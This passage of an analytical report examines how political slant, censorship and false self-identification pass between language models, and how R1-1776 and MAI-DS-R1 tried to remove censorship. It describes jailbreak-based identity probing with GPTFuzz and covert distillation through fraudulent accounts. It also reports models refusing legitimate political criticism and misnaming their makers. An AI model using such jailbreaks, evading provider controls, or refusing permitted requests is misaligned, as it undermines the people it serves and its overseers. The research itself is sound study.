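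They then gave Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, additional pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese text. These were the scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, and ordinary text from CulturaX. Each model then had standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered more favourably about China than the original did on almost 80 per cent of Chinese prompts. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction. After 64,000 examples, the model trained on scripted news replied that China was a democratic country when asked whether it was an autocracy, while the model trained on ordinary text said it was an autocratic state.

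The effect spread to prompts in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with simplified Chinese. Ito and Takaguchi questioned the Japanese derivatives only in Chinese, but a slant learned from Chinese text could also affect the answers these models give customers in Japanese.

For commercial models, whose training data is secret, Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same question in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about Chinese politics, translated into one language and unlabelled, and picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance. A language model then judged a larger set of questions on several more models:

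| Model | Pairs in which the Chinese-prompted answer was more favourable to China (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 |

These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not by how much, so a slight but consistent difference in tone would produce a high figure. The pattern also held for questions about Xi or the party that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

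Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China for reasons unrelated to state control. To test whether state control matters in other countries too, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of a language. They asked 4,941 questions about these countries' politics in the local language and in English. (Fortune's larger total of 6,051 includes questions about other countries.) Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, but national pride alone wouldn't obviously produce it.

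The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on newer models, and all of them still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Guey and colleagues found the same shift in all 11 models they tested, averaging 0.84 points on a four-point range. Switching to Portuguese shifted the answers by only 0.12 points, so most of the shift is specific to Chinese.

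State media in pre-training data is a convincing explanation for why American models lean towards Beijing in Chinese, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of why Chinese models lean further than American ones in English too. In Guey and colleagues' data, Chinese origin moved the score by about as much as the Chinese language did, and the two effects added together. The difference between Chinese and American models was greatest on Taiwan, at 1.5 points, and almost disappeared on questions about the dollar. A gap concentrated on questions of sovereignty looks more like the result of deliberate training, although Chinese developers may simply use more Chinese text. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages, and that it used party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in English.

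Studies differ on how slanted DeepSeek's English answers are. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found DeepSeek's bias on Taiwan's sovereignty worse in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what training text alone would predict. It suggests that the company might have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025), however, found propaganda in just one of R1's 1,200 English answers, against two for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In Chinese, R1 produced about 1.5 times as much as the OpenAI model. That study also asked about topics such as lifestyle and technology, so R1 would have had fewer occasions to recite a position on Taiwan.

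The language of the training answers may affect a distilled model's political slant as much as the teacher model's country of origin. A developer who collects answers on Chinese politics from GPT-4o in Chinese is likely to get a more pro-Beijing set than one who collects them in English. A student model could therefore acquire a pro-Beijing slant from an American teacher, though no experiment has yet tested this.

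### Leanings from American models

Models trained on the outputs of American models could inherit slant too, but there is much less evidence of this. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, come closest to showing American influence on Chinese models. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral values, 20 times under each condition, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey has 36 statements on subjects such as loyalty, authority and purity. The other asks how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce and euthanasia.

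All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey about actions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards Americans, by about a tenth of the overall lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced this lean only a little. On the survey of moral statements, the average Chinese response was also slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to other Chinese people's, but Haslett and colleagues found that the models' lean towards Americans was substantially larger.

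Haslett and colleagues didn't test whether the Chinese models learned American values from ChatGPT's answers, and English-language web text could produce the same result without any distillation. A model's view on divorce is also weak evidence of its position on Taiwan or American foreign policy. The study shows that a Chinese model can follow Beijing on Taiwan and still answer like an American on personal morality, so a single score for political slant would hide differences between topics.

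Other experiments show that training on model-written text can change a student's biases. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) trained students on teachers' answers to neutral prompts. Overall social bias changed by up to 36 per cent, and in one pairing of Llama 2 models the disability bias score rose from 7.71 to 13.88 per cent. But a student's bias sometimes fell even when its teacher was more biased. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls the problem "bias inheritance", but it covers bias in general, not political leanings in particular.

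Training a model on deliberately slanted answers can give it a political slant. *PoliTune* (2024) used answers written by a language model to steer other models towards chosen ideologies, including right-leaning ones. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on slanted answers and found that both took up left-leaning views more readily, possibly because they already leaned left. A student model might likewise pick up a teacher's politics more easily if its base model already leans the same way. Neither study shows that ordinary answers from an American model, collected for mathematics or general chat, would have this effect.

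American teacher models can also pass on a reluctance to criticise foreign governments. Osmonbekov reports tests in which the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write political criticism. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping. A student model that refuses to criticise Xi may therefore have learned this from an American teacher, or been built on an American model.

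### Separating the causes

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region is hard to separate from its language, since a developer's location affects the training text, the languages the model supports and the rules the developer must follow. Comparing finished models can't separate these influences, but training two students from the same base model can. One student would learn from DeepSeek's answers to a broad set of prompts, and the other from a different teacher's answers to the same prompts. A tester would then ask both students and the original base model the same political questions in English, Chinese and at least one unrelated language.

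If S(m, ℓ) is the average slant of model m in language ℓ, the effect of choosing DeepSeek as the teacher is

T(ℓ) = S(student of DeepSeek, ℓ) − S(student of the other teacher, ℓ)

Both students had the same state media in their pre-training data, so a difference between them must come from the teachers' answers or from random variation between training runs. The base model's scores in Chinese and English would show how slanted it was before distillation. If the students differed only in Chinese, DeepSeek's influence would be limited to that language, while a similar difference in every language would suggest that DeepSeek's answers had changed its student's position more generally.

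The second student is necessary because learning to answer like a chatbot can change what a model says about politics. Conmy's experiment already has much of this design. In it, a Llama model trained on Qwen's answers about China denied far more facts about the country than one trained on Gemma's. But the experiment tested whether a model would deny documented facts, so it would miss an answer that was accurate but one-sided. The same comparison, with GPT or Claude as the teacher and reversed questions about American policy, would test for slant inherited from American models.

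## Models that give another developer's name

Researchers use the term identity confusion for replies in which a model identifies itself as another model or names another developer as its maker. These errors are easier to notice than political slant, which takes careful measurement. In March 2026, a researcher typed "hi" to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and it replied that it was Claude from Anthropic. Such replies do not prove covert distillation, although people often cite them as proof. Claude, for example, has also called itself Qwen, which does not show that Anthropic copied Alibaba.

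### How a model arrives at a name

When a user asks "Who are you?", a model predicts a likely answer, as it does with any other prompt. It has no record of its maker to look up. After the words "I am", it might give "DeepSeek" a probability of 70 per cent and "ChatGPT" 20 per cent. It would then call itself ChatGPT in about one conversation in five. These probabilities depend on the general training text, any post-training examples that state the model's name and maker, and the system prompt.

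People mostly write about a model after its release, so the general text used to train a new model contains much about older models and almost nothing about the new one. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, cite reports that GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when developers queried it directly. They argue that a model can't correctly identify itself unless its training teaches it to, and that it otherwise relies on patterns from pre-training.

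Distillation can directly train a model to give the wrong name. If a teacher model's answer includes "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", the student learns to write that sentence like any other. A developer can find most of these examples by searching for the name, but deleting them may not be enough. A base model pretrained on many Claude transcripts from the web could associate Claude's style with its name. If that model is then trained on Claude's outputs with the name removed, it might learn the style and still call itself Claude, though this is a conjecture.

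Even without distillation, a model can give another developer's name because it was trained on chatbot transcripts from the web, where an assistant often answers "ChatGPT" when asked its name. In Chinese transcripts, the assistant is more likely to be Qwen, DeepSeek or Baidu's Wenxin, which would explain why an American model might give a Chinese name only when asked in Chinese.

Developers can usually suppress these habits with identity examples, but only where they supply enough. In a summer 2026 survey of 190 models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave a wrong name in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Alibaba presumably taught them their name in Chinese, and the training didn't fully carry over to other languages. A system prompt that states the model's name can hide such a gap from users.

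### Cases from Bard to Claude

In some of the first cases to attract attention, an American model gave a Chinese name. In one listed by Li and colleagues, a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes, denied that Google had, and gave the same answers when the user switched to English. The user's question had introduced Baidu's name, and each reply made the next more likely to agree with it, so the exchange is best counted as one error. Google's Gemini-Pro also claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese.

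Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to identify OpenAI as its developer and referred a user to OpenAI's website for technical details. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and said that the training data, which many developers share, contained OpenAI links. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark in 2024, it answered every identity question by giving its own name and maker in the same words, so a developer can apparently correct a wrong name quickly, whatever the cause.

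DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known case by calling itself ChatGPT. In a March 2026 survey of 102 models, it still gave another model's name in 16 per cent of its replies, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 39 per cent. In the same survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and as DeepSeek in reply to another. In the summer 2026 survey, an Anthropic model replied that it was Qwen from Alibaba Cloud when asked in Chinese which company had developed it. An Anthropic model also identified itself as DeepSeek-V3 when asked in Russian what model it was.

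### Why the surveys give such different rates

The share of models that misname themselves at least once ranges from 26 per cent in the oldest survey to about 60 per cent in the newest. In the oldest, Li and colleagues collected identity questions from the internet and used a language model to expand the set to 77. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English, and stopped testing a model once it gave a confused answer. Seven of the 27 models gave one. The models included GPT-2, from 2019, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

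The March 2026 survey accessed its 102 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. It used 32 prompts in English and Chinese, repeated some of them, and searched the answers and any visible reasoning for other models' names. The write-up gives a count of 36 models that misnamed themselves in its summary, but 38 in its results. The summer survey used eight short questions in eight languages, repeated each one five times, and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the name from each answer. Both surveys left the system prompt empty and excluded models whose hosts added hidden instructions.

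| Survey | Models | Answers per model | Models with at least one wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 27 | up to 77 | 7 (26%) |
| March 2026 | 102 | 56 | 36 or 38 (35–37%) |
| Summer 2026 | 190 | 320 | about 60% |

A longer test catches more models even if none of them has become more confused. If each answer has a probability p of containing a wrong name, the chance of at least one wrong name in n answers is

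P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that gives the wrong name in one answer out of 200 has about a 24 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, and about an 80 per cent chance in 320. These figures assume that answers are independent, but real errors cluster in certain languages. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave wrong names only in Chinese, so asking it more questions in English would not have uncovered them.

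The summer survey's median model gave a wrong name in under 1 per cent of its answers. Since more than half of the models erred at least once, the median model must have done so one to three times in 320 answers. If GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers, misclassified one in 500, it would wrongly flag about 47 per cent of models that had made no errors. The survey's 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that most models are confused about their identity.

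Across all models, about 8 per cent of answers contained a wrong name, far above the median model's rate, so a minority of models must account for most of the errors. These models differ in which names they give. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in about 95 to 100 per cent of cases, so they seem to have learned a particular identity. The instruction-trained versions of OLMo were similarly consistent in calling themselves ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers, but it seems not to have learned any particular identity, since it used more than a dozen names and the most common made up less than half.

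The survey also included leading questions such as "Are you Claude?" and used three invented names as controls, to show how readily a model says yes to any name. Models accepted "Qwen" most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often on Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own service.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, found that 11 of 41 models misidentified their developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", and a ByteDance model named Alibaba Cloud. These figures need some caution because the table behind them lists only ten sources for the 11 models, and one of them, Morph, isn't among the 41 that the researchers say they tested.

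That table also omits DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, although Zheng and colleagues tested it. In the March survey, 77 per cent of this model's replies contained another model's name, the highest rate of any model. The two projects asked different questions, and the March survey also counted names that appeared only in the reasoning. A claim that a model does or doesn't misname itself therefore means little without the prompts, the language and the scoring rule.

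### Lee and colleagues' identity test

A developer can easily train a model to answer ordinary questions about its name correctly. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (January 2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues proposed a test meant to get past this training and expose what the model had learned from other models. They recorded the correct facts about each model, such as that DeepSeek developed DeepSeek-V3 in China, and prepared 50 starting prompts in several languages about the model's developer, its headquarters, its partners and similar matters.

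An automated tool called GPTFuzz then placed these questions inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model depart from its training. It kept the prompts that worked, rewrote them and tried again, while GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the facts. The score is a simple proportion:

score = attempts that produced a contradictory answer ÷ all attempts

Lee and colleagues report three versions of the score. The loose score counts any contradiction. The strict score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known model or to come from another known developer. The hard score also excludes answers to prompts that contain identity-related words, in case those words suggested the name.

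DeepSeek-V3 scored 34 per cent on the loose measure, 25 on the strict and 7 on the hard. The drop from 25 to 7 suggests that many of the wrong names depended on words in the prompt. GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max also gave many suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none. Human checks of samples from four models confirmed at least 96 per cent of the strict positives, so the judge was classifying the answers correctly, but it is much less certain that these answers measure distillation.

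Lee and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of heavy distillation, but their comparison of base models with their instruction-trained versions counts against this. These are the strict scores:

| Model | Base (%) | Instruction-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8 | 8.2 |

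Each instruction-trained model started from the base model in the same row, so its history includes whatever the base learned from other models' outputs. Further training can't change that history, but it brought the Qwen scores down from about 20 per cent to almost zero. The test therefore mainly measures how well the developer has taught the model its name. Llama-3.1-70B's base version also scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, and Lee and colleagues suggest that base models pick up other models' outputs from the public internet.

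The test can also understate distillation, as it did for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT's outputs, so a good test should have placed it near the top, but it didn't have the highest score. In most of its answers, Phi-4 said that Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, had developed it. Lee and colleagues conclude that its developers deliberately curated the identity data. A company that wanted to conceal distillation could easily do the same.

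A further problem is that some of the jailbreaks ask the model to play a role, and a model pretending to be someone else may well give another name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a method designed for identity questions.

They also found that about 32 per cent of Qwen-Max's strict positives referred to Claude, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. Qwen-Max would first decline to play a role and then identify itself as Claude, in wording strikingly similar to Claude's own replies to the same kind of jailbreak. This pattern of refusal is less likely than a famous name to have come from scattered web pages, but Qwen-Max could still have learned it from a public collection of Claude's answers gathered by someone else.

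Alongside the identity test, Lee and colleagues had a language model rate how similar two models' answers were in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek's own student models provide a check on this measure, because their teacher is known to be R1. On the same set of mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 3.78 against R1 and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 3.77 against R1 and 3.65 against o1-preview. The measure barely separates the real teacher from another reasoning model, so it can't do much to identify an unknown teacher.

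Li and colleagues used dissimilar outputs to argue the reverse. The confused models in their survey differed in how often they used each part of speech, and the researchers concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations (plausible inventions) rather than signs of copying. The result does suggest that the models weren't the same model under different names, but it doesn't rule out distillation, since a student model trained on a limited set of another model's answers could easily keep its own grammatical patterns. The researchers had also assumed from the start that the developers were acting in good faith.

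### How much a wrong name should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a model's answer should change the estimated chance that its developer used another model's outputs:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(answer | distilled) ÷ P(answer | not distilled)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, before asking a model its name, one puts the chance that its developer trained it on Claude's outputs at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. All the figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation:

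| The model's answers about its name | Probability if distilled from Claude | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of distillation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Occasionally wrong, with various names | 40% | 59% | 0.7 | 14% |
| Often wrong, and nearly always "Claude" | 20% | 1% | 20 | 83% |

The first row assumes that developers who distil are as likely as others to train their models to give the right name. A correct name is then no evidence of whether a model was distilled, which fits the case of Phi-4. The last row depends almost entirely on the probability that an undistilled model would consistently call itself "Claude". If that probability were 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 4 and the final probability 50 per cent.

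Nobody has a reliable value for that figure, because measuring it would require a group of models known not to have been distilled. Researchers could start with OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They could remove the texts in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT, retrain the model and see whether it still gives that name.

ChatGPT was the first famous chatbot and appears all over the web, so a model could easily call itself ChatGPT without any distillation. DeepSeek-V3's use of the name is therefore fairly weak evidence of distillation. Kimi's consistent use of "Claude" is stronger evidence, particularly since it uses the name in English too. Claude's answers of "Qwen" or "DeepSeek" are rare and vary with the language, so text from the web seems a good enough explanation.

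Even when a model convincingly gives another developer's name, the name shows only where some of its training text came from. The developer of a model that calls itself Claude might have queried Claude directly, downloaded a collection of Claude's answers, or trained on the outputs of a third model that already called itself Claude. In the last case, the developer might never have used Anthropic's service.

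### Anthropic's account records

Companies that run models as a service have records of who sent which requests, evidence that outsiders lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies used commercial proxy services that spread requests over large networks of accounts.

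Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account and request data, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

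Requests made to collect a model's outputs are much stronger evidence than the name another model gives, because they show the collection itself and identity training can't hide them. But requests alone don't establish which answers a company used to train which released model. The case against MiniMax comes closest to establishing this. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published product plans, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

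DeepSeek's 150,000 answers are less than 1 per cent of the total, but they could still matter a great deal, given that Naseh and colleagues improved a student model's mathematics with only 1,000. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used some prompts to get Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and others to get "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek probably wanted these alternatives to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. If so, Claude may have written some of the evasive answers that DeepSeek's models later learned. Anthropic doesn't say how many such requests there were or which DeepSeek model used the results.

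The names that models give don't correspond to how many requests their developers allegedly made. Anthropic attributes most of the requests to MiniMax, and Zheng and colleagues tested its M2.1 model, but MiniMax is absent from their identity table. M2.1 may have come out too early to benefit from those requests, or MiniMax may have trained it well on its own name.

Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because the three companies compete with it and it uses the campaigns in its post to support American restrictions on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check its attributions without the underlying records. But the claims are specific enough that the accused companies could dispute them in detail, and Anthropic would face legal and commercial risks if it falsely accused named competitors.

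In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation to two American senators. It said accounts run by Alibaba's Qwen team had held over 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Those conversations can't explain why Qwen-Max called itself Claude in Lee and colleagues' test, which took place more than a year earlier.

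### Official accusations and the replies

American officials had made similar claims about OpenAI's models since DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from them (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) describes an April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models.

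The most detailed official statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory from September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also says that DeepSeek used the extracted data to train V3 and R1.

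Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The agencies recommend that American companies make their answers to suspicious requests less useful, for instance by varying the style or quietly sending the requests to a weaker model. A student model trained on such answers could acquire flaws that the provider introduced on purpose.

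The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but the two may not be independent. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities, so some of the agencies' evidence may have come from Anthropic. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule, as if they came from separate investigations, could therefore count the same evidence twice.

The accused companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* reports that Alibaba hadn't answered its questions about the June accusation either. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime, who says that Chinese companies have advanced through lawful data and better algorithms.

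China's government has replied more fully. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry also described distillation as a common and neutral practice through which models learn from one another, and had said in July that many American companies distil from Chinese models. Here the ministry defends the practice more than it denies the particular acts. Chen and Li object that the advisory gives no evidence. It is fair to ask an intelligence agency for evidence of its public claims, but the objection doesn't address the account-level details that Anthropic published in February.

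During the peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But they acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages and so would have absorbed AI-generated text already on the internet. That text would be enough to explain why V3 sometimes calls itself ChatGPT.

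DeepSeek's denial covers only OpenAI's models and R1's reasoning examples, not Claude, other kinds of answers or DeepSeek's later models. It conflicts with the American agencies' claim if the reasoning data they say DeepSeek extracted for R1 came from OpenAI. The name that R1 or V3 gives can't show which account is right, because some answers of "ChatGPT" would be expected either way. Comparing OpenAI's stored answers with DeepSeek's training data could show this, but both companies would have to open private records.

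## Removing inherited censorship by further training

A developer that finds another company's refusals in its model can try to remove them with further training. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Perplexity and Microsoft, which took DeepSeek-R1's published weights in early 2025 and trained them further. Their models started from R1 itself rather than being trained on its outputs, so they began with all of its censorship.

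A student should be easier to repair than R1, at least if its base model discussed Chinese politics freely. Its developer can also delete the censored examples and distil into the base model again. Perplexity and Microsoft couldn't do this with R1, because DeepSeek published its weights but not its training data. Their methods should still work on any model whose weights the developer controls, and Perplexity also retrained one of DeepSeek's students.

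### Perplexity's R1-1776

Perplexity released R1-1776 in February 2025, about a month after R1. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and used it to search its users' questions. It kept questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence if the user had agreed to their use in training, and left out any that contained personal information. This gave it 40,000 prompts, an average of about 130 per topic.

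The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that Perplexity gathered factual answers as well as questions. R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors, so the new answers would have to include reasoning. Otherwise the training might replace the official statements without restoring the reasoning.

Training on new answers can use the same loss as distillation. Suppose that, on a question about Taiwan, R1 has a 1 per cent chance of beginning a normal reasoning section and otherwise leaves it empty. The first token of the new example then has a loss of 4.6, and the correction to that token's score is large. Once the chance reaches 90 per cent, the loss is 0.1 and each correction is about a tenth as strong as the first. Training therefore makes the censored answer unlikely but may not erase what produced it.

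In an example from eWeek, researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided any financial prediction and restated China's claim to the island. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation against American firms.

*R1 1776*, Perplexity's page about the model, describes a censorship test with more than 1,000 multilingual examples, similar to the one the company used on DeepSeek's Llama student. Perplexity also reports that the model did as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning. But if the censorship test covered the same 300 topics as the training, it couldn't reveal censorship on subjects the experts had missed.

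### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1, released in April 2025, on far more data. In the company's announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. They collected keywords, turned each into several questions and translated the questions into various languages. R1 and some of Microsoft's internal models then helped produce the answers and the reasoning.

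Some of the training answers for R1's replacement therefore came from R1 itself. This is sensible if R1 encodes the facts and merely fails to output them, and answers in R1's own style are probably easier for its derivative to learn. But an answer from R1 can keep an official framing without being a refusal, and the announcement doesn't mention any check of the training answers for political slant.

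Microsoft added 110,000 examples of safe behaviour from Tulu 3's published training data, so it was training the model both to refuse some requests and to answer others. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour, MAI-DS-R1 produced less than half as much harmful content as R1 or R1-1776. In one published example, R1 and R1-1776 wrote a script for a romance scam, but MAI-DS-R1 declined. In Naseh and colleagues' terms, Microsoft reduced R1's local censorship and strengthened its global censorship.

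Microsoft tested the first of these changes with 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent of them and R1-1776 answered 99.1 per cent. Hassan and colleagues say that their model answered 2.2 times as many as R1, which means that R1 already answered about 45 per cent of the prompts that were supposed to be blocked. Perhaps R1's censorship varied between runs, or some of the translated questions got past it.

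Microsoft also had an internal language model score each answer from 0 to 4 for satisfaction. MAI-DS-R1 scored 2.1 times as high as R1 and 1.3 times as high as R1-1776. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1-1776 scored lower because its answers follow a template and, though factual, are sometimes less relevant. The scoring instructions were about relevance, so an answer could score well and still be wrong.

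Microsoft reports in its model card for MAI-DS-R1 that R1-1776 had a "significant regression" on a set of mathematics problems in Chinese. This seems to contradict Perplexity's claim that its training did not reduce R1's mathematical ability, but both could be true if Perplexity tested mathematics mainly in English. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, though its claim is easy to check because both models' weights are public.

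Such a side effect wouldn't be surprising. Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it is a mistake to see it as a removable filter over a neutral core. Training a model to remove censorship changes those weights again, so a developer should retest the model's other abilities, including in the languages of the new examples.

### R1-1776's facts compared with R1's

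Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1-1776 on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found no refusals or template answers. This is better evidence than Perplexity's own test, because the prompts came from a list of topics the researchers had drawn up separately. Their classifier doesn't count factual errors as censorship, so they compared the accuracy of the answers in a second test.

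For that test they took 600 of the prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They paired R1-1776's answer to each prompt with one from the original R1, which they had induced to answer. Two OpenAI models then judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1's answer in 58.17 per cent of cases and o3 in 62.5 per cent. If the judges had chosen at random, each figure would almost always have fallen between 46 and 54 per cent.

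In one published comparison, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional government. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false and preferred the answer from R1, which traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described him as a signatory of the charter.

Surprisingly, the model trained on factual answers did worse. Perhaps some of Perplexity's answers contained details that R1 had never learned, and training on them taught the model to give confident details whether or not it knew them. The prompts it answered worst might also have been far from the 300 topics. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

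It also doesn't show how often R1-1776 is wrong, because the judges had to choose one answer even when both were equally accurate. Let e be the share of prompts on which the answers are equally accurate and the judge picks at random, and let d be the share of the remaining prompts on which R1 is better. If the judge is otherwise reliable, R1's share of the choices is

e/2 + (1 − e)·d

GPT-4.1's result is consistent with very different findings about R1-1776, depending on e. If e is zero, R1 was better on 58 per cent of prompts. If e is 80 per cent, R1 was better on 91 per cent of the remaining fifth, or about 18 per cent of all prompts.

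The judges may also be unreliable. A model can recognise an error about an obscure dissident only if it has learned the facts, and it may rate an inaccurate answer as accurate because it is detailed or well organised. Two judges from the same company could easily share these weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a second opinion usually provides.

Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge whether the original R1's answer or R1-1776's was closer to one from o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model. It chose the original R1's in 69.83 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that R1-1776 may still be biased, but an answer can differ from o3-mini-high's in style or emphasis without being biased. If historians checked even 50 of the answers against documents, that would give better evidence on accuracy than another model judge.

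### What censored models know and what they state

A model that has stopped refusing can still state something false or leave out the central fact. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures separately. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

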